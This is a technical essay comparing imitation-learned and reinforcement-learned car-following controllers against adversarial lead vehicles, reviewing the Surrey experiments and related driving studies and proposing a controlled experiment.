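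Simple danger thresholds detect the mistake too late. The safety system in the DDPG paper requires braking when the headway drops to 1.6 seconds or the time to collision drops to 2.5 seconds. If the follower in the example holds its speed after reaching a two-second headway, it crosses the headway threshold 0.9 seconds later, when it needs to brake at 3.7 m/s². It crosses the time-to-collision threshold after 1.2 seconds, when it needs to brake at 4.1 m/s², more than the most slippery road allows.

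To diagnose a failure by the reinforcement follower, one would first check its pedal inputs when the lead vehicle braked. If the follower was still speeding up with a long headway, it has the same flaw as the imitation follower. Rapid switching between gas and brake would instead suggest unstable control, and this follower did, on rare occasions, change suddenly from gas to brake in ordinary driving. If it braked fully from the start but slowed at only about 4 m/s², the road was too slippery for the gap, and the follower's mistake was driving so close at that speed.

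## Separating the learning method from the training conditions

The Surrey comparison tested one network per learning method. The adversary was new in every run, but the two followers were always the same, so the 11,227 and 16 crashes describe only those two networks. Kuutti and colleagues accordingly conclude that the reinforcement-learned model is more robust. Showing that reinforcement learning produces more robust followers in general would require ruling out the other differences in how the group trained the two networks. There are at least seven: hard braking by the lead vehicle, slippery roads, hours of driving, a memory layer, an acceleration input, a penalty for crashes and the replay of crashes.

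### Another imitation follower, trained on the same recordings

The most useful control is the plain mixture density network, which Kuutti and colleagues trained on the original imitation follower's recordings. With lead speeds of 12–30 m/s, it crashed 63 times per run, compared with 800 for the original follower. Its training data included no hard braking, slippery roads, or extra hours of driving. The network also had no memory, and its training neither penalized nor replayed crashes, so none of these factors can explain the drop.

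What changed was the output and the loss. Instead of a single pedal value, the mixture density network outputs a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and training makes the demonstrator's action a as likely as possible by minimising

L = (a − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

In the test, the network applied μ and ignored σ², so random actions didn't make it harder to exploit. With unlimited data and a large enough network, this loss and the squared error would lead to the same μ, the demonstrator's average action in each state. In a small network, the two losses can lead to different values of μ, because dividing by σ² gives errors more weight where the demonstrator is predictable. An error of 0.05 adds 0.5 to the loss if σ is 0.05, but 0.03 if σ is 0.2. This weighting changes which situations the network fits most closely, and possibly what it does outside them.

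Whether this caused the improvement is unknown, because other things may have changed too. The mixture density paper lists a learning rate of 0.0001, while Kuutti and colleagues trained the original with 0.01. There was also only one network of each kind, and they started from different random weights. Lucky starting weights are not the most likely explanation, because another variant had a similar 51 crashes per run. That variant also learned to predict the actions that preceded crashes, but didn't yet use those predictions to correct its driving. Luck among the adversaries is unlikely, because the difference of 737 is more than three times the rough standard error of 200 estimated earlier for the original's mean.

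The control doesn't show that imitation can match reinforcement learning, because the reinforcement follower had no crashes in this speed range. The mixture density network also crashed once in ten hours of ordinary traffic, where neither original follower crashed. Its largest relative speed there was 14.6 m/s, compared with 8.9 m/s for the original imitation follower. The network may have a weakness at high speed that its adversaries couldn't expose, because they were limited to 30 m/s while the ordinary lead vehicle drove at up to 40 m/s. The group didn't publish a trace of that crash.

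Still, two imitation followers trained on the same recordings differed by 737 crashes per run, while the better one differed from the reinforcement follower by 63. The figure of 800 is therefore weak evidence about imitation learning in general, or even about imitation of calm driving.

### Harder traffic, and more of it

The reinforcement follower's most obvious advantage was its experience with hard braking. The roughly 200 emergencies in its training could have taught it to brake when the gap is closing fast, regardless of headway.

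The fit is not perfect, though. The adversaries braked while the follower was catching up from a long headway. The scripted emergencies weren't timed to the follower's behaviour, so a well-trained follower was probably in that position for only a few of them. The imitation follower also coped with ordinary emergencies without having trained on any.

*ARC* provides some evidence that harder experience helps. Kuutti and colleagues continued training the original imitation follower against 25 adversaries at once, which reduced its crashes from 800 to 78 per run. Training against a single adversary raised crashes to 1,150, so difficult traffic helped only when it was varied. But this training adjusted the follower to make its adversaries fail instead of copying a demonstrator, so it added interaction and a new training signal as well as harder traffic. The group's papers don't include the simpler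 test of recording IPG Driver in hard-braking traffic and training a follower to copy those recordings.

Such recordings might help less than expected, because IPG Driver isn't especially good in emergencies. In an example that Kuutti and colleagues plot, the lead vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² on a slippery road, and IPG Driver ends up considerably closer to it than the reinforcement follower does. Copying this driver more faithfully in emergencies could make the imitation follower worse. Reinforcement learning isn't limited by a demonstrator's skill, which is an advantage of the method when the demonstrator is mediocre.

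Differences in road friction during training could also explain the result. Neither follower can measure friction, so one that trains on all kinds of road has to brake early enough for the most slippery. One that copies driving on dry roads can learn to brake later, because late braking works there.

The published averages suggest that some of the imitation follower's crashes happened on roads that weren't slippery, so this is probably not the whole explanation. In the 12–30 m/s range, probably four adversaries caused all the crashes, about 1,000 each, and their first came after 245 episodes on average. That left each with an average of 2,255 episodes, about 810 of them with a friction coefficient of 0.6 or less. Even if all 810 had ended in a crash, each adversary would have caused nearly 200 more on roads where the follower could brake as hard as the lead vehicle. The group chose the friction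 for every episode, so a count of crashes by friction would show how much slippery roads contributed.

The reinforcement follower trained on 200 hours of driving and the imitation follower on two. The extra hours probably mattered mainly because the reinforcement follower spent them in varied traffic and, early on, driving badly. More hours give a follower more chances to meet rare combinations of speed and gap, but another 198 hours of the same calm traffic would mostly have repeated the imitation follower's first two. More recordings reduce a follower's errors in the kind of traffic they come from, and the adversaries succeeded by creating a different kind.

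An imitation learner could also be trained under all of these conditions. IPG Driver is a program, so researchers could record it driving for 200 hours on slippery roads behind a lead vehicle that brakes hard.

### Memory and the acceleration input

The reinforcement follower's memory layer and acceleration input could have helped it detect the lead vehicle's braking early, in the situation the imitation follower handled badly.

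Neither memory nor an acceleration input is necessary for withstanding the adversaries, since the repaired imitation follower in the mixture density paper had neither and five adversaries never crashed it. The reinforcement follower may still have needed them, but the version of it without memory never faced an adversary. In the emergency on the slippery road, that version's headway fell to 1.56 seconds, compared with 1.73 seconds for the version with memory, which is a small difference from a single example.

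Adding the same features to an imitation learner could make it worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. The network mistakes this effect of braking for its cause, so when it drives the car itself, it doesn't brake until the light comes on, which can't happen until it brakes.

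They tested this by adding the previous action to the inputs in several simulated tasks, including the video game Pong. The networks with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the error on held-out demonstrations and the score in play. They cite a similar result from driving in the video game GTA V. An imitation learner that received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrator better but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 without that input. The spread between runs was large.

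The driver's recent pedal use can be inferred from the car's own acceleration, much as it can from the brake light. IPG Driver's recordings contain 50 samples a second, and a pedal moves little in 20 milliseconds, so predicting that the driver will repeat the current action is nearly always right. A follower that learned to repeat its current action would keep accelerating when the lead vehicle braked, as the imitation follower did.

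This makes the disagreement over the imitation follower's inputs important. If the 2019 paper is right and the network received its own acceleration, this confusion could have caused some of the crashes. The improvement from 800 to 63 might then come from dropping that input, since the mixture density network didn't have it. If the later papers are right, this explanation fails. Anyone with the saved network could check quickly by counting the weights in its first layer, which has 150 for three inputs and 200 for four. The follower's prompt braking in ordinary emergencies suggests that any such effect was weak, at least when it was cruising steadily.

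### The crash penalty and the replay of crashes

The crash penalty and the trauma memory could together have taught the reinforcement follower to brake in time even when its headway was long.

The group's later reinforcement-learned followers suggest that neither was essential. In their paper on safety cages, Kuutti and colleagues describe a full-size DDPG follower that kept a safe distance from its adversaries, and they don't mention a trauma memory for it. The follower crashed 30 times in 5,000 training episodes. Its ordinary replay memory held a million decisions, so each crash dropped out of the memory after about 133 full episodes.

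A second full-size DDPG follower trained with the safety cages switched on. It had no collisions in training, so it never received the crash penalty and had no crashes to replay. Instead, it learned about danger from a small penalty of 0.1 for triggering the cages. When run without the cages, it kept a slightly longer headway from its adversaries than the first DDPG follower did, and its headway varied less.

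The explicit penalty may also add little because a crash ends the episode, and a follower that earns about one point per decision then loses about 100 points of discounted future reward. The penalty is not enough to prevent crashes, since the undersized DDPG network crashed in every ordinary episode despite it.

All three full-sized reinforcement-learned followers withstood adversaries in the 12–30 m/s range. They were trained with two different algorithms, so the result for the one in the Surrey comparison is unlikely to be a fluke. But all three had the same reward, memory layer, inputs and varied training traffic, so we can't tell from their results whether their robustness came from the learning method or the training conditions.

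### The case for a real difference

In reinforcement learning, the follower experiences the results of its own mistakes, an advantage that harder recordings can't fully give an imitation learner. Without that experience, an imitation learner's errors can grow with the square of the length of the task, as Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010).

In ordinary traffic, the imitation follower's errors didn't build up like this. Over ten hours and 900,000 decisions, its headway never fell below 1.74 seconds.

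The adversarial crashes fit the theory better. By accelerating while the lead vehicle braked, the follower could end up closing at 11 m/s, as in the worked example. The recordings would hardly ever contain this situation, because the recorded lead vehicle braked at no more than 2 m/s² and IPG Driver would have had to hold its speed behind the braking lead vehicle for 5.5 seconds to close that fast. The mistake therefore put the follower in a state for which it had no example, and it then braked too late or too weakly. A reinforcement-learned follower that made the same mistake in training would have reached that state and learned to brake there.

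This is a good argument for training on the follower's own states, but imitation learning can do that too. Ross and Bagnell's remedy was a form of imitation learning in which the learner gradually takes over from the demonstrator during training. DAgger, which Ross and colleagues developed later, is simpler: the learner drives, the demonstrator labels the states it reaches with the correct action, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far. These steps are then repeated. The labeling takes a lot of work for a human demonstrator, but IPG Driver could label millions of states automatically.

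The Surrey group tried something similar on their undersized imitation network. They added the safety system's braking commands to the training data and trained the network for another 100,000 steps. In the next ten-hour test, the safety system overrode 198 of the network's decisions, down from 360, and the minimum headway rose from 0.78 to 1.15 seconds. The group did not compare this network with one trained for longer on the old data, so the added commands may explain only part of the improvement.

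Simchowitz and colleagues also distinguish methods by whether they interact with the environment during training. Their proof that errors can grow exponentially applies to any algorithm that learns only from a demonstrator's recordings and returns a simple policy. This includes offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings without driving. A follower trained that way would count as reinforcement-learned but would lack the advantage of interaction.

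Other theoretical work suggests that plain imitation works better than its reputation implies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitation with a log-likelihood loss, the kind used for the mixture density network. They proved that, for a deterministic demonstrator and a policy that applies the same rule at every step, the loss in performance grows only in proportion to the task's length, not to the square of that length. Without further assumptions, querying the demonstrator during training can't improve on this.

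The theorem doesn't explain the drop from 800 to 63 well. It assumes that the network can represent the demonstrator exactly and that the learner drives in the same environment as the demonstrator did, but an adversary changes that environment. Simchowitz and colleagues add that the proof requires a very strict kind of accuracy, which no learner can reach when a deterministic demonstrator's actions are continuous, as pedal positions are.

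Causal confusion is another reason to expect trouble from imitation. In calm traffic, headway and relative speed usually indicate the same pedal. When the lead vehicle pulls away, for example, the growing headway and the speed difference both favour the gas, so a network can predict the demonstrator well while relying too much on headway. Only rare situations, such as a long gap that is closing fast, show how much weight the demonstrator gives to each. A reinforcement-learned follower creates such situations whenever it drives too fast, and it then learns from the reward which actions work.

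This error differs from the one de Haan and colleagues describe. Headway does influence how IPG Driver drives, so the imitation follower would have given too much weight to a real cause, whereas the brake light in their example isn't a cause at all. They train one network to drive with any subset of its inputs, then find the best subset by driving or by asking the demonstrator. This could remove a misleading acceleration input, but it couldn't correct the balance between headway and relative speed, because a follower needs both.

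Researchers still disagree about how to explain such failures. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), some attribute them to a shift in the data caused by the learner's own actions, and each known case has needed either its own fix or the burdensome step of asking the demonstrator again.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A fair comparison would change one thing at a time. Four kinds of follower with the same layers, memory and inputs would be enough to separate the main explanations. Each follower in the table differs from the one above it in one way.

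| Follower | Traffic in training | States in training | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, calm traffic | Dry roads, gentle braking | The demonstrator's | The demonstrator's pedals |
| Imitation, varied traffic | All roads, some hard braking | The demonstrator's | The demonstrator's pedals |
| Imitation with corrections | All roads, some hard braking | Its own | The demonstrator's pedals |
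| Reinforcement | All roads, some hard braking | Its own | Headway reward and crash penalty |

The scripted lead vehicle does not react to the car behind it, so the three followers in varied traffic can train behind the same 2,500 recorded speed profiles. The follower in calm traffic should get the same number of hours. Recording 208 simulated hours of IPG Driver would take about ten hours with CarMaker running at full speed.

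Each kind of follower needs several training runs from different random starting weights. With three followers per method, all of a given method's followers would beat all of the other's by luck 1 time in 20, and with five, 1 time in 252. Experimenters should also put equal effort into tuning each method's settings, such as the learning rate, and judge them by the same driving test, since the mixture density result suggests that such details can matter a great deal.

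Every follower would then face five new adversaries for 2,500 episodes each, for a total of 100 adversaries and 250,000 episodes in one speed range. That is two and a half times the size of the whole Surrey comparison. Ten graphics processors would finish in about eight days at the speed of the reinforcement follower's original training. If the experimenters extend the search against one follower because its adversaries are still improving, they should extend it for every follower. The reinforcement followers should apply their mean action, as the imitation followers do, so that randomness doesn't protect them. Replaying each adversary's successful manoeuvres in front of the other followers would help show whether a follower with few crashes was robust or just hard to learn against.

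The experiment must also test the demonstrator, IPG Driver, against adversaries. If they crash it often, a perfect copy would crash too, and the experiment would need a better demonstrator before it could be used to evaluate imitation. IPG Driver runs only inside CarMaker, and in real time when an adversary is learning against it, so five adversaries would need nearly nine days on five machines.

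If IPG Driver holds up, the comparison is easy to interpret. If imitation in varied traffic does as well as reinforcement learning, the training conditions would explain the Surrey result. If it still crashes but imitation with corrections doesn't, the benefit comes from training on the follower's own mistakes, which either method can do. The reward itself would explain the difference only if the corrected imitation follower also crashes and the reinforcement follower doesn't. It would then be worth training reinforcement followers without the crash penalty, the crash replay or the memory layer to find out which of them matters.

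## Checking the result against other driving systems

No other group appears to have tested both an imitation-learned and a reinforcement-learned follower behind this kind of hostile lead vehicle. Qin and colleagues also used a hostile lead vehicle, but the car behind it had a hand-written controller. The closest evidence comes from full driving systems, which steer as well as brake and share the road with many other cars. Three studies directly compare imitation with learning from simulated driving, and only one includes road users that try to cause crashes. Several others expose reinforcement-learned drivers to an adversary but have no imitation-learned driver for comparison.

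### Ordinary and difficult city traffic

The largest direct comparison comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate model rated each segment by how likely one of Waymo's own planners was to crash or nearly crash in it. In the tests, the learned driver controlled one car while everyone else on the road repeated their recorded movements. A run failed if the car hit something or left the road.

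The comparison covers four methods. Behaviour cloning copies recorded actions, as the imitation follower did. MGAIL also learns by imitation, but it drives in the simulator during training and learns to reach the same kinds of states as the human drivers. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is reinforcement learning without demonstrations, and BC-SAC combines SAC with behaviour cloning. The table shows the share of runs that failed, averaged over three training runs.

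| Method | Hardest 1%, trained on all segments | Hardest 1%, trained on the hardest 10% | Whole test set, trained on all segments | Whole test set, trained on the hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 9.7% | 5.8% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| MGAIL | 7.3% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| SAC | 5.3% | 4.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| BC-SAC | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 2.8% |

With training on all segments, Waymo's cloned driver did better than the reinforcement-learned one over the whole test set but failed almost twice as often in the hardest 1%. The same reversal appeared in the Surrey comparison, but the difference at Waymo was far smaller, and nobody in Waymo's recorded traffic was trying to cause a crash.

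The test itself may have caused some of SAC's failures in ordinary traffic. The SAC driver covered only 78% of the distance the human drivers did, and a replayed car can't brake for a slow car ahead. Lu and colleagues show one case in which the SAC driver slows down in an intersection and the car behind hits it. In *Argus* (2026), replayed cars hit a different driver from behind in 147 scenes because it drove more slowly than the car it had replaced. Lu and colleagues didn't sort SAC's failures by type, so the size of the effect is unknown.

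The combined method did best in the hardest traffic. BC-SAC maximises

E[Σ γᵗrₜ] + λ E[log π(a|s)]

The first term is the expected reward from driving in the simulator, and the second is higher when the policy makes the recorded human actions more likely. The weight λ sets the balance between them. In familiar situations both terms guide the policy, but in unfamiliar ones only the reward does. The reward for collisions is simply min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, so it is zero beyond 1 m and −0.6 at 0.4 m. A similar term penalises leaving the road.

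Trained on the hardest 10% of segments, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL in the hardest 1%. It isn't clear that BC-SAC was much better at avoiding the car ahead. In a sample of 40 failures for each method, BC-SAC was at fault for running into another vehicle in 7 and MGAIL in 8. The methods differed more in light side contacts, with 8 for BC-SAC and 16 for MGAIL.

This training method would also need changes for highway following. The discount factor was 0.92, so if the simulator ran at the recordings' 15 steps a second, a penalty three seconds away would count for only about 2% of its full value. A follower closing fast on a distant car has to start braking more than three seconds before a collision.

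### Changing only the speed control

Car following needs no steering, so the most relevant experiment on a full driving system changes only how the system learns to control its speed. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *PerlAD* with a camera-based system in CARLA. The system always learned its path by imitation, but it learned its target speed by imitation in one version and by reinforcement learning in another.

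Training the reinforcement-learned version starts from a recorded scene and samples 32 target speeds. It simulates two seconds of driving at each speed and makes the speeds with above-average rewards more likely. Hitting a vehicle reduces the reward by 30 points, and hitting a pedestrian reduces it by 50. Gao and colleagues tested the versions on ten difficult routes.

| Speed control | Driving score | Routes with full marks | Collisions per 100 m |
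|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 32.8 | 0 of 10 | 0.74 |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.0 | 2 of 10 | 0.39 |
| Reinforcement learning, full system | 74.0 | 4 of 10 | 0.09 |

Replacing imitation with reinforcement learning for speed alone nearly halved the collision rate and doubled the driving score. Training for the full system also coordinates the speed with the learned path and lets the simulated traffic react to the car.

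The score overstates the gain in safety, because the imitation version sometimes lost points by getting stuck at the start. Ten routes is also a very small sample, and the ablation doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs. Even the better of the two basic versions hit something about every 260 m, so neither is comparable to a follower that can drive for ten hours without a crash.

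The traffic contained no hostile lead vehicle, and Gao and colleagues note that their model of other road users doesn't cover extreme adversarial behaviour. The system's top target speed was also only 12 m/s, the lowest speed that any Surrey adversary could drive at. On a highway, a two-second simulation would often end before the crash. In the earlier example of a follower 75 m behind a much slower car, the collision comes after 4.2 seconds, so every trial would end without a penalty.

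Gao and colleagues also compare whole systems on emergency braking. The full PerlAD system succeeded in 68% of these scenarios, against 18% for SparseDrive, their imitation-learned baseline. But Hydra-Next, which by their account does not use reinforcement learning, reached 62%, while Raw2Drive, which does, reached 60%. In a separate test where traffic ahead brakes suddenly and the view is partly blocked, the imitation-trained ReasonPlan scored 91.7 and PerlAD 87.0. These systems differ in much more than their training method, so the results are weak evidence about imitation itself, but they do show that imitation-learned systems can handle sudden braking well.

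### Harder recordings, practice and penalties

Experiments on full driving systems also give some evidence on three of the differences between the Surrey followers: training traffic, practice and a crash penalty.

Lu and colleagues came close to testing the effect of harder recordings. When they trained the cloned driver only on the hardest 10% of segments, its failure rate in the hardest 1% fell from 9.7% to 5.8%. Its gap to SAC shrank from 4.5 percentage points to 1.5, even though SAC also improved. This suggests that much of an imitation learner's weakness in difficult traffic can come from calm recordings. Training on just the hardest 1% worked less well, with a failure rate of 7.7%, probably because 40,000 segments were too few to learn from.

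MGAIL closed the rest of the gap. When both were trained with the harder segments, MGAIL failed in 4.2% of the hardest runs and SAC in 4.3%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. MGAIL receives no reward for avoiding collisions, but it practises in the simulator. An imitation method therefore did as well as reinforcement learning in the most difficult traffic and much better over the whole test set, which goes against a simple reading of the Surrey result.

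In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) tested the value of practice more directly. They first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning in self-play, where copies of the same policy drive all the cars. The teacher received exact positions and speeds. They then trained a student to drive from simplified camera images using DAgger, with the teacher supplying the corrections. The student is therefore close to the "imitation with corrections" follower in the proposed experiment, with a reinforcement-learned driver as its demonstrator.

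After adapting the students to real camera images, the group tested them in HUGSIM, a simulator built from real street scenes. With the same planning network, plain cloning scored 18.6, DAgger with one learning car 30.1, and DAgger in self-play 33.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the student's own states, which needs no reward for the student, although the teacher learned its skill from one.

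A penalty for crashing can also reduce collisions without this kind of practice. PerlAD's trials all begin in recorded scenes and last two seconds, so the system never learns from situations that its own driving has built up over a longer time. Gao and colleagues trained one version with a reward only for staying close to the recorded path, which amounts to imitation by trial and error. It had 0.83 collisions per 100 m, about as many as the version with imitation-learned speed control, so trying out different speeds wasn't enough by itself to reduce collisions. Adding the collision penalty cut the rate to 0.41.

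### A cloned driver that did better in hostile traffic

Rowe and colleagues provide the only direct comparison, among adversarial road users, between planners cloned from human driving and planners trained in self-play. The cloned version sometimes did better. The comparison covers two planning networks, each in both versions. The regression planner outputs a single path, while the scoring planner proposes 64 paths and picks the one it rates highest. The tests used HUGSIM, whose scenes come in four levels of difficulty, with the most adversarial traffic in the level labelled Extreme.

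| Difficulty | Scoring planner, cloned | Scoring planner, self-play | Regression planner, cloned | Regression planner, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.3 | 67.4 | 60.3 | 65.8 |
| Medium | 34.6 | 51.9 | 8.0 | 38.8 |
| Hard | 18.8 | 19.1 | 11.5 | 13.1 |
| Extreme | 32.5 | 21.6 | 25.8 | 24.6 |
| Average | 35.7 | 38.5 | 20.7 | 33.2 |

Self-play training raised the average mainly through the Medium scenes. In the Extreme scenes, the cloned scoring planner was ahead by 11 points and the cloned regression planner by about one. Rowe and colleagues say the cloned scoring planner did better only at the Extreme level, but their table also shows it ahead in the Easy scenes.

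They attribute the Extreme result to speed. The cloned driver tends to drive fast and so escapes cars that try to hit it, whereas the self-play driver gives way to them and often gets stuck. Over the whole test, the cloned driver's average speed at impact was 5.3 m/s, against 1.9 m/s for the self-play driver. The same car has more than seven times as much energy at the higher speed. This supports their view that the cloned driver was less safe, but impact speed doesn't show how many collisions each driver had. They base the rest of their explanation on watching individual runs.

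If they are right, the result wouldn't carry over to car following, because driving fast can help a car escape an attacker beside or behind it but brings a follower closer to a hostile lead vehicle. Their one example of a lead vehicle slowing to a stop fits the Surrey ordering. The cloned driver keeps its speed and hits the stopped car, while the self-play driver slows down and then steers around it. They say the cloned driver crashes because human recordings contain too few such situations. But this is a single example that they chose, and a follower confined to its lane couldn't steer around the stopped car.

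The Extreme scores also depend heavily on the training data. The regression planner scored 25.8 there when cloned from human driving on real camera images, but 4.9 when cloned in the simplified simulator and then adapted. An 11-point difference between two drivers trained on different data is therefore hard to attribute to the learning method.

Self-play isn't a substitute for adversarial traffic, because the other cars are also trying to avoid crashes. Rowe and colleagues vary the teacher's reward from car to car, so some drive cautiously and others aggressively, but none gains from being hit. *CounterPlay* (2026) points out that a driver trained in self-play meets only copies of its own policy. The policy *CounterPlay* starts from had trained this way for 100 billion steps, yet it still crashed at an intersection among cars that followed a simple rule-based model. *DriveZero* (2026) found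 no consistent advantage for self-play over training a single driver with reinforcement learning, even with twice as many training updates.

### Reinforcement-learned drivers against adversaries

In tests without an imitation-learned driver, reinforcement learning mostly wasn't enough to make a driver robust. These tests can't confirm the Surrey ordering because they don't compare the two kinds of driver.

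The most favourable result for reinforcement learning comes from Behzadan and Munir, whose adversary could ram its target from any side. They compared a driver trained with DDPG, a reinforcement learning method, with Olethros, a hand-built program that plans its route using a model of the car. Over 100 runs, the trained adversary took an average of 51 seconds to hit the reinforcement-learned driver and 22 seconds to hit Olethros. It also needed 890 episodes of training against the reinforcement-learned driver, compared with 470 against Olethros.

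Behzadan and Munir nevertheless call the reinforcement-learned driver "more resilient but less robust", because the adversary collected more reward against it, 15,400 points against 13,900. That reward is hard to interpret because it may partly measure how long the cars stayed in contact. By their formula, the adversary can gain at most 200 points per step, and only while the cars are colliding, so a total of 15,400 requires at least 77 steps in contact. The time before the crash is easier to interpret, but it could depend on each driver's speed, which they don't report. They tested only one driver of each kind, and the adversary eventually hit both.

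Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving Policies*, trained two drivers to cross a T-intersection in CARLA using camera images. Without an adversary, neither collided with another car in 50 test episodes. They then added a third car as an adversary, trained for only 101 episodes. When its reward favoured leaving the road, the two drivers spent on average 55% and 40% of an episode in collision with other cars, and over 90% off course. With an adversary rewarded for collisions, they spent 19% and 10% of the episode in collision.

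Surprisingly, the adversary without a collision reward caused more collisions. Sharif and Marijan argue that its unusual driving gave the other two cars confusing camera images. But both drivers had trained with no third car at the intersection, and neither was tested with a harmless one, so the mere presence of another car could explain some of the errors. The Surrey followers had always trained behind a lead vehicle and received exact measurements, so this kind of confusion couldn't affect them.

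Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested driving systems in more varied traffic in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*. They took recorded Waymo scenes and made the other cars' movements riskier, for example by adding sudden cut-ins. On 100 test scenes, the collision rate rose from 21% to 44% for a SAC driver and from 21% to 47% for a driver trained with TD3, a relative of DDPG. It rose only from 9% to 13% for their own method, which combines reinforcement learning with imitation of an expert that takes over when the system predicts danger. This fits Waymo's finding that the combination works better than reinforcement learning alone, but the method also penalises predicted danger during training, which may explain some of the gain. A rival method with a similar danger signal but no expert takeovers went from 12% to 29%, so the takeovers probably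 account for part of it.

These drivers crashed in a fifth of ordinary scenes, so even without an adversary they were much weaker than the Surrey reinforcement follower. Their adversaries could also approach from the side, where braking may not help.

Crash rates also depend on the adversary. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) reports that the same driving method had a crash rate of 19% in replayed traffic and between 20% and 32% against four kinds of adversary. Crash rates from different studies therefore can't be ranked against each other.

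Performance in ordinary traffic did not predict robustness even among reinforcement-learned drivers in the same test. In *SafeBench*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022) trained four drivers with different reinforcement-learning algorithms in ordinary traffic, then tested them on 2,352 dangerous scenarios in the CARLA simulator. Their collision rates ranged from 60% to 83%. These rates are high partly because the group kept only scenarios in which at least two of the four drivers had crashed. The soft actor-critic (SAC) driver had the best overall score in ordinary traffic (0.833) and the worst in the dangerous scenarios (0.497). The proximal policy optimisation (PPO) driver scored 0.819 in ordinary traffic and was clearly the best in the dangerous scenarios, with 0.622.

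## Making the followers harder to crash, and testing them again

The Surrey group tuned the imitation follower against adversaries, trained a similar network on recorded crashes, and added simple rules that force the car to brake. Other groups have trained reinforcement-learned drivers against adversaries of their own. Some of these methods cut crashes by 90% or more, but others made the driver worse, and one prevented crashes by keeping the car more than half a kilometre behind the lead vehicle.

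### Why a retest needs new adversaries

A repair can remove the mistakes that the old adversaries exploited and leave others in place, or create new ones.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 48% of games, while an adversarial blocker won about 87%. The adversarial blocker never stood up, but its strange posture made the runner fall over without contact.

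The group then trained the runner further against this blocker, and the blocker's win rate dropped to about 10%. But new blockers trained against the repaired runner won at least as often as the first one originally had. They used a different trick, lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Retesting with only the old blocker would have suggested that the repair had almost solved the problem.

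The repair also made the runners worse at the normal game. A runner that trained only against the adversarial blocker forgot how to play against a normal one. Another runner trained against both kinds, chosen at random, and still lost 57% of its games against the normal blocker, up from 48%.

Car following should be easier to repair than this, because a lead vehicle controls only its own acceleration. Gleave and colleagues found that their attack worked much less well on simpler robots, where the adversary controlled fewer of the quantities its victim observed. Even so, retraining may leave weaknesses that only a new adversary would find. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a driver, trains adversaries against it, retrains the driver among those adversaries, and then evaluates it in the same adversarial traffic. This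 tests whether the driver learned to handle those adversaries, but not whether it is now hard to exploit.

The Surrey group trained five new adversaries for each repaired version of the imitation follower. Each adversary started from random weights and trained for up to 2,500 episodes, with lead speeds of 12–30 m/s.

### Tuning the imitation follower against adversaries

Kuutti and colleagues call their first repair Adversarially Robust Control (ARC). The follower starts as the original imitation network and trains at the same time as its adversary, on the adversary's own loss:

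L_A = −log π(a|s) · A − βH

Here a is the adversary's acceleration and A is its advantage. The adversary's updates lower this loss and the follower's raise it, so the follower doesn't need its own reward or a demonstrator to correct it.

This only works if the loss depends on the follower's pedals, so the adversary receives the pedal value as an extra input. Suppose braking has an advantage of 7.92 and the adversary's network gives it a probability density of 2. The first term of the loss is then −7.92 × log 2 = −5.5. If slightly less gas from the follower would lower that density to 1, the term would rise to 0, so the update moves the follower towards less gas. Over time, the follower should learn to drive in ways that make successful attacks less likely.

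A follower could also achieve this by staying so far back that no attack can reach it. The group therefore added a penalty for departing from the original follower's pedal action, a_IL, in the same state. The follower's full loss is

L_P = −L_A + λ|a_P − a_IL|

where a_P is its own action and λ is 50,000. A difference of 0.01 in the pedal adds 500 to the loss.

The table shows the results of both tests. For the first two tuned versions, the adversary was already trained and didn't change. For the others, each adversary kept learning along with the follower.

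| Version | Crashes per run with new adversaries | Episodes to first crash | Crashes in ten hours of ordinary traffic | Minimum headway in ordinary traffic | Mean headway in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 800 | 245 | 0 | 1.74 s | 1.99 s |
| One fixed adversary, no penalty | 0 | – | 0 | 1.97 s | 21.08 s |
| One fixed adversary, with penalty | 2,490 | 3 | 55 | 0 s | 3.30 s |
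| 1 learning adversary | 1,150 | 16 | 0 | 1.55 s | 2.02 s |
| 5 learning adversaries | 456 | 538 | 0 | 1.74 s | 1.99 s |
| 10 learning adversaries | 224 | 532 | 0 | 1.74 s | 1.99 s |
| 25 learning adversaries | 78 | 1,146 | 0 | 1.74 s | 1.99 s |
| 50 learning adversaries | 320 | 775 | 0 | 1.74 s | 1.99 s |

The version without the penalty had the fewest crashes, so an engineer who ran only the adversarial test would have picked it. But it had almost stopped following the lead vehicle, with a mean headway of 21 seconds and a mean distance of 585 m.

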